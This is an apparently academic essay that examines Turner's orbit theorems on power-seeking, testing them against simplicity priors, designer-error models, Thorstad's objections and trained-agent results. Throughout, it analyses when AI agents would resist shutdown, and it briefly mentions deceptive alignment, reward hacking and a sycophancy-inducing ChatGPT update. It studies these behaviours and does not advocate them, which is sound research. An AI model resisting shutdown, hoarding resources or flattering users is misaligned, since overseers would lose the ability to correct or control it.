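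These proportions would be probabilities only if someone picked a set of functions uniformly at random, which itself counts every set equally. Igel and Toussaint recognise the problem, but argue that the rare closed sets are unlikely to be the ones that matter in practice, because real problems usually have a notion of which points are neighbours. A set of functions whose values never jump from the lowest possible to the highest between neighbours can't be closed, since some permutation would put the highest value next to the lowest.

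We can apply the same idea to rewards. Suppose a robot can end up in one of four states, ordered by power consumption as off, standby, slow and fast, and the rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order. In the full orbit of 24 arrangements, "off" has the highest reward in a quarter. If the designer never puts 0 and 3 next to each other, 12 arrangements remain, and "off" has the highest reward in a third of them. If the rewards of neighbouring states can differ by at most 1, only 0, 1, 2, 3 and its reverse remain, and "off" has the highest reward in half. Smoothness favours states at the ends of the row, such as "off", because they have only one neighbour.

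Turner and Tadepalli do not cite the optimization papers, and those papers do not compare the two literatures either, but the comparison helps connect missing goals with unequal weights. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) calls a distribution "block uniform" if it gives functions in the same orbit equal probability, and treats the theorem about closed sets as a special case of Igel and Toussaint's general result. A uniform distribution over a closed set is block uniform. Over a set that isn't closed, it gives some members of an orbit equal positive probability and the others zero. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (Marshall and Hinton, 2009) also lists both closure and block uniformity as crucial assumptions. Objecting that some permuted goals are impossible therefore differs only in degree from objecting that they are unlikely.

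The rarity of closed sets matters much less for Turner's inequality than for an exact tie between algorithms. The orbit of the rewards 3, 2 and 1 for candy, chocolate and the hug has 63 non-empty subsets, and only the whole orbit is closed under permutation. But 52 of the subsets meet Turner and Tadepalli's condition for a majority. Another 4 don't meet it, but waiting is still optimal for at least as many of their members as candy is. Candy is optimal for more members in the remaining 7. Designers don't choose their plausible goals by picking a subset at random, though. In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) raises a related problem for search algorithms by asking when an average over a closed set stops reflecting benchmark results.

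### Are our ways of specifying goals expressive enough?

Turner answers the worry about closure by saying that people have quite expressive ways of specifying objectives, so the condition will hold in the situations that matter. This is consistent with the remark about a trillion states, because a designer who can't set every state's reward separately can still adjust the weights of a few features, and often that is enough for the argument.

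The reply is fairly convincing for a bare majority, which requires one plausible partner that favours survival for each plausible goal that favours shutdown. Anyone who could reward a robot for being off could presumably reward it for being in the workshop instead, and most tasks people want done require a working robot.

The reply is less convincing for the very large majorities that Turner derived from raw states and histories, because these require very many plausible partners for each goal that favours shutdown. Suppose a reward has ten features, each marking a different kind of final state, and one of them is "off". Swapping that feature's weight with another's gives each such goal at most nine partners, so the guaranteed share for survival is 9/10, however many states the environment has. More features would raise this share, but only if designers would use them independently.

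The word "plausible" also causes difficulty. If it covers every reward function that a programmer could write, closure is easy to satisfy, but the set includes a vast number of goals that nobody would choose, and there is little reason to count them equally. If it covers only the goals that designers would seriously consider, equal counting is easier to defend. But designers consider those goals because they serve some purpose, and a permuted goal usually doesn't serve it. For example, a team might add a large bonus for accepting shutdown to every reward function it writes. The team could just as easily program the bonus for the workshop instead, but none of the reward functions on its list would include that, and all of them would favour "off".

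## Simple goals: does a simplicity prior rescue the count?

Ruling out some goals and weighting the rest equally only crudely describes what people are likely to specify. A simplicity prior gives some probability to every reward function that a program can compute, and less to those that need longer programs. If a program computes one member of an orbit, adding instructions for the right permutation gives a program for any other member, though some permutations take many bits to describe. The prior therefore includes every permuted version of a computable goal, but it can give members of the same orbit very different probabilities.

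ofer, who proposed the log of past actions, also suggested defining instrumental convergence by weighting each reward function by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues it. ofer thought these weights should probably involve a simplicity prior. In a forum post from June 2021, Turner tried to prove something about power-seeking under such a prior.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a reward function R, written K(R), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes R on a chosen universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. The simplicity prior makes the probability of R proportional to 2^−K(R), so each extra bit halves it. If we fill the machine's program tape with coin tosses instead, the probability of getting R matches this prior to within a constant factor.

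This prior is very far from exchangeable. Suppose an environment has a trillion numbered states, and a reward function gives 1 to the even-numbered states and 0 to the odd ones. A very short program computes this function. Nearly all of its permutations scatter the 1s without any pattern, and the shortest program for a typical one is close to a trillion bits long. Counting permutations equally gives the original function the same weight as each of the others, while a simplicity prior makes it astronomically more likely than almost any one of them.

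### A safe square and its mirror image

Turner introduces the argument with Minesweeper, a game in which the player uncovers squares on a grid, some of which hide mines. Specifying a goal is like making the first click in an unfair version where even that click can hit a mine. The older theorems about IID priors correspond to knowing that at least half the squares are mined. That knowledge is little cause for alarm if all the mines might be on the right and we always click on the left.

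The orbit theorems correspond to knowing that, for every square, either it or its mirror image across the diagonal is mined. So the mines can't all be on the right, because some squares on the left have mirror images that are also on the left.

Suppose a program picks a safe square, such as column 2, row 7. Adding an instruction to swap the two numbers gives column 7, row 2, which must be mined. The new program is only a few bits longer and barely slower. Turner concludes that procedures for picking safe squares can't be much simpler or faster than procedures for picking mined ones.

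The instruction "swap the two numbers" is equally short for a small board and a huge one. Some permutations in an MDP are harder to describe, which later caused a problem for the proof.

### The bound, step by step

Turner's theorem covers any MDP that meets the conditions of the main orbit theorems, but the robot example is enough to show how it works. Let φ again be the swap between Off and Workshop. Let P(left) be the total probability of the reward functions that favour going left to shutdown, and P(right) the total probability of those that favour going right.

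1. As before, the swap pairs every left-favouring reward function R with its own right-favouring one, φR.
2. A program can compute φR by computing R and then applying φ. It needs the shortest program for R, a description of φ, and some fixed code to join them. If c is the length of that code, K(φR) ≤ K(R) + K(φ) + c.
3. Since each extra bit halves the probability, φR has at least 2^−(K(φ) + c) times the probability of R.
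4. Adding this up over all left-favouring reward functions gives

P(right) ≥ 2^−(K(φ) + c) × P(left)

This is the earlier ratio bound with one partner for each goal and ρ = 2^(K(φ) + c). If K(φ) + c is 15 bits, right-favouring goals have at least 1/32,768 of the probability of left-favouring goals. At 100 bits, the guaranteed fraction is about 10^−30.

Turner acknowledged that the bound looks weak but called it very loose, and a simple example supports this. We can make the program "give 1 in Off and 0 elsewhere" reward Workshop instead by replacing "Off" with "Workshop", without adding code to swap the two states. If the machine's codes for the two states are equally long, so are the two programs, and the two goals are equally likely. The bound is loose here because it allows for the length of a swap that the shortest program doesn't contain.

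The argument also works in reverse, because applying the swap to a goal for which Workshop is the single best ending produces one for which Off is best, and adds the same number of bits to the goal's description. Turner presented the theorem as showing that simplicity priors give power-seeking a non-negligible probability, but by the same reasoning they give shutdown one too.

### What the constant has to include

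Turner originally claimed that the constant in the exponent did not depend on the environment. A short program could try every permutation of the states until it found a permutation φ that met the theorem's conditions, so describing φ would take few bits however large the environment was.

Turner corrected this in a comment under the post. The search program needs a description of the MDP to check the conditions, and the length of that description has to count too. Otherwise every string would count as simple, because a short program can output any string by copying it from its input. The bound is therefore weaker for more complex environments.

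Shah made a similar claim in the discussion of Turner's pixel-flipping agent. A reader asked about priors that favour simple goals, and Shah answered that the results would change quantitatively but the conclusion probably wouldn't, because for every reward function that doesn't favour power-seeking, one could construct N that do, each at most a small constant more complex.

A commenter made two objections. The first was that specifying which of the N permutations to apply also takes bits. Picking one of 1,024 permutations, for example, takes about 10 bits, which divides each partner's weight by 1,024. All 1,024 partners together then have no more weight than a single partner would have without those extra bits. Shah agreed that the extra complexity must include a term that grows with log N, but still expected power-seeking to be at worst a little less probable than the alternative.

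The second objection was that the "small constant" has to include a representation of the whole MDP. The commenter argued that even a very simple MDP, together with the code for checking permutations, would need far more than 100 bits. Shah then retracted the original claim and marked the paragraph as wrong. Shah still thought that similar results were likely to hold in practice, but that the case for them was weaker and the effect was probably weaker too.

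In that exchange, Turner was defending a different conclusion and did not retract anything. The conclusion was that there is no instrumental convergence for utility functions over actions and observations, whose orbits split evenly. A short program can reward any chosen action at any chosen time, so Turner expected a simplicity prior to leave this conclusion roughly unchanged.

The commenter's figure of 100 bits applies to a program that has to search for a suitable permutation, but we can sometimes specify one directly. In an environment with a trillion states, naming a state takes about 40 bits, so naming two states to swap takes about 80, whatever the dynamics are. This avoids describing the environment, but it still gives a guarantee of only about 10^−24, before we count the bits in the joining code.

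Turner's original constant would be right under a slightly different prior, in which every reward program can read a description of the environment that doesn't count toward the program's length. A short search program could then find the permutation in any environment. Such a prior might suit an agent that already has a detailed model of the world and forms its goals in terms of that model. Choosing this prior adds a further assumption about where goals come from.

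### Can many permutations make up the difference?

After the correction, Turner still hoped that combining many permutations could improve the bound. The proof uses only one, but at least half of all permutations turn a given shutdown goal into one for which power-seeking is at least as good as shutting down. An environment with 60 states has about 8 × 10^81 permutations. Turner thought it implausible that all the useful ones were complex, and expected that adding up their contributions might give power-seeking a significant share of the probability.

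Adding them up does help. We can list all the permutations of n states in a standard order and describe each one by giving n and its position in the list. This requires no description of the environment, because we no longer need to find a particular permutation that works. If half of the permutations turn R into a goal that strictly favours power-seeking, their contributions add up to at least

2^−(K(n) + c + 2) × P(R)

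where K(n) is the length of the shortest description of the number n, and c now includes the code for reading the list. One of the two extra bits comes from using half of the permutations, and the other from rounding the length of a list position up to a whole number of bits. If we use the coin-toss version of the prior, each contribution comes from a different program, so we don't count any probability twice.

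A number like a trillion has a short description, so this bound can be much better than one that includes a whole environment. It comes close to what Turner first claimed, even though nearly every permutation in the list is complex. But no improvement to the bound can give power-seeking a majority, because of a standard result called the Kraft inequality.

The inequality applies when no complete program is the beginning of another, which is the usual requirement for a simplicity prior. Suppose we toss a coin repeatedly to generate a program. A particular program of length ℓ appears at the start of the tosses with probability 2^−ℓ. Two different programs can't both appear there, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. Applied to the shortest descriptions of the permutations, this gives

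Σ 2^−K(φ) ≤ 1

Now take one goal R that favours shutdown. Each permutation that turns it into a power-seeking goal guarantees that goal a probability of at least 2^−(K(φ) + c) × P(R). Adding these guarantees over any collection of permutations gives at most

2^−c × P(R) ≤ P(R)

since c is the length of a piece of code and can't be negative. Adding over all the goals that favour shutdown, the total guaranteed to power-seeking is never more than the total probability of those goals. This argument therefore can't show that power-seeking has a majority, even in an environment where 999 permutations in every 1,000 favour it.

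An environment with 60 states has 60! permutations. If their descriptions are all the same length, each permutation contributes a weight of at most 1/60!, so half of them together contribute at most 1/2. A larger environment has more permutations, but each takes more bits to describe, and the two effects cancel. The same limit applies to other computable ways of transforming goals, because they also need descriptions.

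This method gives only lower bounds, and the true probabilities can be much higher, so its limit does not show that power-seeking goals are improbable. For example, suppose the robot's goal always rewards a single state, and the codes for the five states are equally long. The simplicity prior then makes the five goals equally likely, so right is twice as likely as left to be strictly better. This matches the count exactly, although adding up permutations would never prove it.

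### Simple on which machine?

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Turner recognised that some machines might make it especially easy to express goals that don't favour power-seeking, and gave this as a reason why the theorem couldn't guarantee a majority. The forum post *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior* considers the probability that training produces an AI with a catastrophic value function. It shows that if even one such function is possible, the choice of machine can bring this probability as close to 0 or 1 as we like.

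We can build a machine of this kind for the robot. It outputs the goal "1 in Off, 0 elsewhere" unless the program begins with ten zeros, in which case it ignores the zeros and runs the rest normally. It is still universal, because it can run any program after ten zeros. But random coin tosses begin with ten zeros once in 1,024 times, so the shutdown goal has a probability of at least 99.9%. Turner's bound still holds on this machine. Every other program, including any that performs the swap, is now ten bits longer, so the bound is too weak to conflict with the 99.9%. If we build the machine around the Workshop goal instead, survival is almost certain.

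Nobody would seriously propose either machine, and most people would want one that resembles an ordinary programming language. *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior* suggests choosing a machine that matches the biases of the training process, but adds that this is hard to do. Matching them would require knowing which goals the process tends to produce, and the simplicity prior was supposed to help us estimate that.

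The dependence on a machine also affects another of Turner's arguments. The orbit theorems apply to any prior, so at least as many permuted versions of the simplicity prior favour power-seeking as favour the alternative. Turner adds that if the original bound is close to the truth, meaning that almost all the probability is on goals that don't favour power-seeking, the permuted prior makes power-seeking extremely likely.

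But each permuted version is a simplicity prior for another machine, one that runs the original machine and then permutes the reward function it outputs. So "most permuted priors" means "most of these machines", with each permuted version counted once. Someone who thinks one machine describes the origin of goals better than the others has no reason to count them equally. The assumption about which goals are likely has become an assumption about which machine, or programming language, to use.

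Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, discusses the same dependence in Solomonoff prediction, a general method for learning from data that starts from a simplicity prior over hypotheses. One response is that the priors for different machines converge as more data comes in. This might reassure someone who can watch an agent for a long time, but it is little help in forecasting whether a new agent will accept its first shutdown command, because that forecast has to be made before most of the data comes in. Neth also lists the well-known problem that the Solomonoff prior is not computable. Even people who agreed on a machine could not calculate the forecast exactly.

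### Simple goals that need no permutation

Simple goals may still tend to favour keeping options open, for reasons unrelated to permutations. In an earlier forum discussion, Turner pointed out that the reward functions people write usually add up over time and depend on what the agent observes. They can't assign a separate value to every possible history of the universe, so they tend to reward something the agent can do repeatedly in many situations. An agent with such a goal has a reason to keep itself running. Turner suggested that power-seeking goals might therefore have most of the probability under a simplicity prior over computable utility functions.

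For example, a program that gives a warehouse robot one point for each box it moves is very short, and the robot earns more points the longer it works. We can specify this goal without permuting a shutdown goal, so the Kraft argument doesn't limit how likely such goals are. Shah made a related point about agents that maximize an explicitly represented utility function. Such a function must be fairly simple, and Shah thought simple ones were particularly likely to produce goal-directed behaviour.

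These are plausible reasons to expect many simple goals to favour survival, but some don't. A program could give a point for every minute the robot spends switched off, or subtract a point for each unit of energy it uses. A constant reward is simpler still, and makes every action equally good. To show that goals favouring power-seeking have most of the weight, someone would have to add up the weights of the short programs on each side, using a machine that resembles the way agents get their goals. Neither Turner nor Shah attempted this.

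A reader of Turner's post proposed comparing power-seeking goals with goals that match what people want. Suppose the simplest goal that matches what people want needs at least 20 more bits than the simplest function, and that turning a simple function into a power-seeking one adds only 15. The simplest power-seeking goal would then be at least 5 bits shorter than the simplest goal that matches what people want, and therefore at least 32 times as likely. On this argument, even a weak bound would be worrying, since goals that people would be happy with might be rarer still.

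Turner found the conclusion plausible but wasn't sure the sketch worked. The simplest function is probably constant, and permuting a constant function changes nothing. The reader replied that the argument should start from the simplest function that distinguishes between the two actions. The repaired argument still compares only the shortest member of each group, and one group might contain many more members of nearly the same length. The groups also overlap. A robot that does what people want usually has to stay switched on, so its goal would count as favouring power-seeking under the theorem.

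Turner no longer endorses the 2021 post. In a 2024 note on Turner's website, Turner stands by the post's technical explanations but says that its speculation seems wrong. For example, the post claimed that deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its designers' aims, is prevalent. Turner now says that nobody knows this. Turner also rejects the post's treatment of reward functions as specifications of an agent's goals, and now thinks of reward mainly as a signal that controls how training changes a system. If that is right, the length of the program that computes a reward function may be a poor guide to what a system trained on it will pursue, whichever machine we use to measure that length.

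## An objective chosen by a designer

A simplicity prior treats a goal as the output of a randomly typed program. But designers write objectives for a purpose, and a designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown can try to write a reward function that makes it do so. To see what we can learn about the agent from that function's permutations, we count them in one example and then suppose the designer makes mistakes. We assume the agent pursues exactly the reward function its designer writes, though a trained network might not.

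### Counting an orbit of 1,680

Thorstad describes such an agent in the environment that Dreamland modified. The environment has eight states: shutdown, the start, and a left and a right room, each with an entrance and two inner states. The agent values shutdown at 3, each inner state on the left at 2, each inner state on the right at 1, and the start and both entrances at 0. As a list, these values are (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1).

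Eight different rewards would have 8! = 40,320 arrangements. Here three of the rewards are 0, two are 1 and two are 2, so the orbit has 8!/(3! × 2! × 2!) = 1,680 members.

Under average reward, only the states the agent can keep visiting forever matter. According to Turner and colleagues, the agent in this environment can stay forever in shutdown, in either inner state on the right, or in one inner state on the left, L. It can't stay in the other left inner state, M, but it can alternate between L and M and collect the average of their rewards. Shutdown is therefore strictly best when its reward is higher than the reward of L, the reward of each inner state on the right, and the average reward of L and M.

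| Reward on shutdown | Ways to arrange the other seven rewards | Ways that make shutdown strictly best |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 210 | 210 |
| 2 | 420 | 108 |
| 1 | 420 | 3 |
| 0 | 630 | 0 |

If shutdown has the 3, nothing can match it. If shutdown has a 2, the 3 and the other 2 must go on the start, an entrance or M, where the agent can't stay. There are 12 ways to place them and 10 ways to arrange the 1s and 0s in the remaining five states, making 120 arrangements. In 12 of these, M has the 3 and L has a 1, so alternating between them also averages 2 and ties with shutdown, which leaves 108. If shutdown has a 1, then L and both inner states on the right must have the three 0s, and M must have the other 1. The 3 and the two 2s can then go on the start and the entrances in 3 ways.

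Shutdown is strictly best in 321 of the 1,680 members, or 19%. Staying on is strictly better in 1,210 (72%), and the remaining 149 are ties. Swapping the 3 on shutdown with any other entry makes the agent stay on. For example, swapping it with the last 1 gives (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), and the agent goes right.

### Was the agent lucky?

This agent goes to shutdown whatever the count, because permuted values are, as Thorstad puts it, motivationally inert. In the 2024 version of the argument, Thorstad distinguishes two readings of "most". On an internal reading, "most" describes how an agent with given beliefs about reward will act. But if the agent is unsure which reward function is right, its beliefs already include that uncertainty, so it has no further reason to consult the permutations. On an external reading, "most" describes what would have happened if the designers or the environment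 had been slightly different.

Only the external reading could support a forecast, and under it a designer would produce a shutdown-seeking agent only by luck. Thorstad replies that, on this reading, designers have very little control over what they produce. Choosing the right reward function may be hard, but anyone who relies on that difficulty has to argue for it.

The person who met the old lady at the crossing could have had different parents, genes and upbringing. It doesn't follow that they could easily have preferred to rob her, because whatever taught them to help also taught them not to rob. Thorstad expects that a highly intelligent agent could likewise reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, even with imperfect training data and an imperfect capacity for moral learning.

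That expectation needs its own support, because knowing what is right is different from being motivated to do it. Thorstad (2024) agrees. The narrower point about luck depends only on how the agent got its values, which Turner and colleagues do not model.

### A designer who sometimes misses

We can add a simple process. Suppose a designer writes the intended reward function with probability 1 − e, and otherwise writes a random member of its orbit, each equally likely. The probability that shutdown is strictly best is then

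P(shutdown) = (1 − e) + e × 321/1,680 ≈ 1 − 0.81e

At e = 0.1 this is about 0.92. Shutdown loses its majority only when e is above about 0.62, so the designer would have to miss the intended function more than half the time. At e = 0.1 the intended function is also about 15,000 times as likely as any other single member of the orbit, so the earlier bound based on ratios guarantees almost nothing here.

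In the same model, the forecast depends on what the designer wanted. If the intended values were (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1), which make the agent go left, staying on would be strictly better with probability 0.97 at e = 0.1. Both reward functions belong to the same orbit.

Thorstad claims that the number of bad options does little to make a bad choice more likely, and this model supports that claim. Suppose that the process that gives a person their values has a 1% chance of failing, and that a failure shuffles those values at random. If the only options are helping and robbing, the person has a 0.5% chance of preferring to rob. Adding blackmail and murder raises the chance of preferring a crime to 0.75%, and adding a thousand more crimes brings it close to the 1% limit. The risk therefore no more than doubles, even as the share of permutations that favour crime approaches 100%.

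But the result depends on errors affecting the whole goal at once. If the designer instead values each bad option separately, and each has an independent 1% chance of being ranked above the good one, the chance that at least one of n bad options is ranked above it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 1% for one option, 3% for three and 63% for a hundred, so the number of options matters a great deal.

Thorstad's case is convincing for a person because our mistakes about robbery and blackmail aren't independent. Someone who understands why one is wrong will usually understand why the other is too. A designer who penalizes all harm with one rule is in a similar position if the rule works. A designer who lists forbidden outcomes one by one is closer to the second model, and should worry more as the list grows.

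### Do real mistakes look like permutations?

Thorstad's eight values fit a simple formula that gives 3 points for being in shutdown, 2 for an inner state on the left and 1 for an inner state on the right. We can make some ordinary mistakes in this formula and see what happens.

| Mistake | Resulting values | Best place to end up | Permutation of the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown gets 2.5 points instead of 3 | (2.5, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1) | shutdown | no |
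| Shutdown gets 1.5 points instead of 3 | (1.5, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1) | left room | no |
| The shutdown term is missing | (0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1) | left room | no |
| The shutdown term has the wrong sign | (−3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1) | left room | no |
| The weights for shutdown and the right room change places | (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 3, 3) | right room | of the weights only |
| The rewards of shutdown and one inner right state change places | (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3) | right room | yes |

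A permutation has to keep the same list of rewards, so a wrong weight, a missing term or a wrong sign usually doesn't produce one. Reversing every sign would be a permutation if the rewards were −1, 0 and 1, but it isn't one here. Exchanging two weights isn't one either, because the right room has two inner states, so the 3 now appears twice. The only literal permutation in the table is the last row, where a designer gives the correct rewards to the wrong states.

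*Reward misspecification* also has a narrower meaning than "any mistake". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term only when a proxy, the reward used in training, doesn't preserve the true order of preference. The first row isn't misspecified by that definition, because shutdown still ranks first at 2.5.

Whether a mistake makes the agent stay on also depends on which term it affects. Shutdown is still best if the designer leaves out either of the other two terms or reverses its sign. If the designer leaves out one of the three terms at random, shutdown is still best two times in three. The next table compares three designers who err with probability e.

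| What the designer writes after an error | P(shutdown) at e = 0.1 | Error rate at which shutdown loses its majority |
|---|---|---|
| A random member of the orbit | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| A random assignment of the weights 3, 2 and 1 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| The intended function with two unequal rewards exchanged at random | 0.97 | never |

The third designer makes small mistakes, each of which swaps two unequal rewards. There are 23 such swaps, and only the 7 that move the reward of 3 make the agent stay on. So even if this designer always made a mistake, shutdown would be best with probability 16/23, or 70%. Yet all the resulting functions are in the same orbit, where those that favour staying on outnumber those that favour shutdown by 1,210 to 321. Knowing that an error is a permutation is therefore not enough to predict its effect, because functions near the intended one can behave quite differently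 from typical members of the orbit.

Some models of error don't involve a jump to another member of the orbit. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents a misspecified reward as a mixture, α times true acceptability plus (1 − α) times a spurious feature. With the eight states and a spurious reward of 3 on L and 0 elsewhere, shutdown is worth 3α and staying in L is worth 2α + 3(1 − α), so shutdown remains best as long as α is above 3/4. A mixture with α = 0.9 therefore always leads to shutdown here, whereas a designer who writes the correct reward 90% of the time sometimes writes one that doesn't.

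### Mistakes that tests don't catch

Designers also try their reward functions out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target while preferring dirt paths to grass. Her test environments contain no lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it, and in the real world the robot drives straight through. They model how likely Alice is to write a particular proxy as

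P(proxy) ∝ exp(β × true return in the training environment)

where the true return measures how good the resulting behaviour is by Alice's real standards, and β measures how good she is at choosing. If β is 0, every available proxy is equally likely. When the available proxies form an orbit, that is exactly the counting measure. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the proxies that work best in training, but the model still doesn't distinguish between proxies that work equally well there.

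Suppose a very careful designer chooses the eight-state agent's reward function from the orbit. If shutdown is available during testing, the designer will pick one of the 321 functions that make it strictly best, and the agent will accept shutdown. If shutdown isn't available, the best behaviour in testing is to go left, and 586 functions in the orbit reliably produce it. Once shutdown becomes available, it is strictly best for only 118 of those 586, or 20%. The tests ensure that the agent chooses the correct room, but they barely change the original 19% for shutdown.

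Equal counting can therefore be reasonable for the part of a reward function that tests don't determine, even when the designer does everything else very well. But a designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown would presumably test for it, and would have little reason to choose at random from an orbit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues address the problem by making the robot treat its reward function as evidence of what Alice wants. The robot then avoids lava because it takes into account that her tests provided no information about lava.

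### What the defenders need

Turner and colleagues reply that well-meaning designers may still struggle to avoid bad incentives. That difficulty makes shutdown avoidance likely in an agent meant to accept shutdown only if designers make errors often, or if their errors fall mainly on the rewards that matter for shutdown, and the size of the orbit doesn't establish either condition.

Experiments show that plausible mistakes can cause bad behaviour. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, a Covid response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Five proxies led to a drop in true reward. These were one of the four with a wrong weight, three of the four that measured the wrong thing or ignored part of the goal, and the one that covered only part of the environment. In one traffic simulation,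 the true aim was to shorten commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Larger models learned to stop cars from merging onto the highway, which kept highway traffic fast but left the merging cars stuck.

These mistakes don't resemble random permutations. The correlation across states between a reward function and its permutations averages zero. Pan and colleagues instead measured correlation across runs of a policy, and found that proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most cases, including some where optimizing the proxy did harm. However, they chose the nine proxies themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often designers fail. Blocking a highway ramp is also not an example of resisting shutdown.

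Thorstad suspects that misspecification will matter less as systems get better at understanding instructions. Stuart Russell imagined a system that cures cancer quickly by giving everyone tumours to experiment on. Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, which rejected it for the right moral reasons. But designers of language models still have to combine reward signals, and can get the balance wrong. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The weighting was wrong even though the model could have explained why flattery is unhelpful.

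Another defence treats a permutation as standing for a mistake in specifying the reward. Turner once suggested that this is often, though not always, a reasonable way to think about it. The defence requires that the permutations that make an agent avoid shutdown correspond to mistakes people make often enough to matter. As the table of mistakes shows, they rarely correspond literally, but a mistake can have the same effect as a permutation. For example, leaving out the shutdown term changes the agent's choice in the same way as moving the 3 to the left room. In that case, the argument depends on evidence that people leave out such terms, and the permutation only illustrates the mistake.

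Defenders can make a stronger case by naming a specific mistake that leads towards power. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies reward functions that treat useful steps as valuable for their own sake. In its example, an agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward M before returning to the common state. Suppose each visit to the goal requires about 100 steps of waiting, so that pursuing the goal earns roughly M/100 per step. If a proxy reward function mistakenly assigns M/20 to the intermediate state, staying there forever earns about five times as much proxy reward as pursuing the goal. The true reward is then −1 at every step, which is the worst possible average.

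This mistake turns the rewards 0, −1 and M into 0, M/20 and M, so it isn't a permutation, and counting permutations can't show how likely it is. Marklund and colleagues give a reason to expect it. People often choose something because of what it will lead to, and a standard method of learning rewards from their choices can wrongly count that anticipated benefit as reward. Under the conditions of one theorem, the learned reward function equals the anticipated value of each state, up to a constant. Money and continued operation are useful steps towards many goals, so an agent that learned to value such steps for themselves might well hoard resources or resist shutdown. Marklund and colleagues prove the severe result only for the three-state example, and they think their definition of the mistake is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice. Still, their argument supports the defenders'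 worry better than the orbit does, because it explains why errors would tend in one direction.

One could still reply that even a small chance of error matters when the stakes are high. With e = 0.1, the eight-state agent has a 7% chance of strictly preferring to stay on. If ten teams each built such an agent and made their errors independently, there would be a just over 50% chance that at least one agent would prefer to stay on. If they all copied the same reward code, that chance would still be 7%.

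This reply doesn't need a majority, so neither Thorstad's point about luck nor the threshold of 0.62 refutes it. But it does need an estimate of e, and we get only the 72% that multiplies e from the orbit. If e is 10%, the risk would rise only from 7% to 10% even if every error made the agent stay on, whereas lowering e to 1% would cut the risk tenfold.

The reply also works only if staying on leads to something terrible. The eight-state environment contains no people to harm, and an agent can prefer the left room to shutdown without being willing to fight for it. Thorstad compares this with money, which nearly everyone wants more of but very few people rob a bank to get.

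## Trained networks: counting goals against what training produces

The eight-state agent pursued exactly the reward function its designer wrote. Developers can't write a goal into a neural network this way. They adjust the network's parameters until it scores well on training examples, and only then find out what it does in other situations. Two papers extend the orbit argument to such systems. One permutes the rewards that developers use in training, and the other permutes the part of a goal that training leaves open.

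### Permuting what goes into training

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter θ and picks an outcome, and write p(A | θ) for the probability that the outcome belongs to the set A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that, for every θ,

p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) implies p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ)

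Whenever the procedure leans towards A, permuting its parameter makes it lean towards B. The main theorem, used earlier for plausible goals, is here applied to parameters. If there are n suitable permutations, then in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters make the procedure lean towards B as towards A.

Suppose Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Turner and Tadepalli compare four ways of choosing:

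| How the procedure chooses | Share of each orbit that makes survival likelier than death |
|---|---|
| Takes the outcome with the highest utility (no ties) | 2/3 |
| Reads a number from 1 to 6, and dies only if it is 1 | 5/6 |
| Ignores its parameter and picks an outcome at random | all |
| Ignores its parameter and always dies | none |

The last procedure is not retargetable, since no permutation affects it. The second has five permutations that work, each swapping 1 with another number. But anyone who sets the number to 1 gets death every time, so the count of 5 to 1 is a good forecast only if people are equally likely to choose each of the six numbers.

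Turner and Tadepalli treat training as another such procedure, with the reward weights as its parameter and a trained policy as its output. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room, whatever reward weights its users put on the items. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores so much more of the game that permuting the weights probably would change where it goes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that advanced training will therefore produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward.

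The link between capability and retargetability is plausible, because an algorithm is useful for many tasks only if changing the reward changes what it learns. The theorem requires only that permuting the reward changes the network's behaviour in the right way, not that the network pursues its training reward. But it still counts each permutation of the reward weights equally, and developers don't pick the weights at random.

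Suppose developers train a network on a thousand addition problems and their answers. If they shuffled the answers among the problems, nearly every shuffle would keep the network from learning to add. The training process is therefore extremely retargetable away from addition, but networks still learn to add because developers give them the right answers.

### Permuting what training leaves open

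Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, keep the training rewards fixed and ask which goals an agent could have learned from them. They call a reward function training-compatible if the trained agent's action in every state it visited during training is the best one under that function. Many reward functions pass this test, because training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited. Permuting the rewards of those unvisited states turns one training-compatible goal into another.

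They then put the trained agent in a new state, where it can either shut down or carry on. They assume that rewards are never negative, that the agent can't get back to any state it knows from training, and that it cares enough about the future. Take any state that the agent can keep returning to, and let V be the number of visits it can expect to make there, with later visits discounted. The agent visits the shutdown state only once. If shutting down is optimal, then

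r(shutdown) ≥ V × r(other state)

When V is greater than 1, the shutdown state must therefore have the higher of the two rewards. Swapping them makes carrying on better, because the agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly. If n states are like this, there are n swaps, and at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, setting ties aside.

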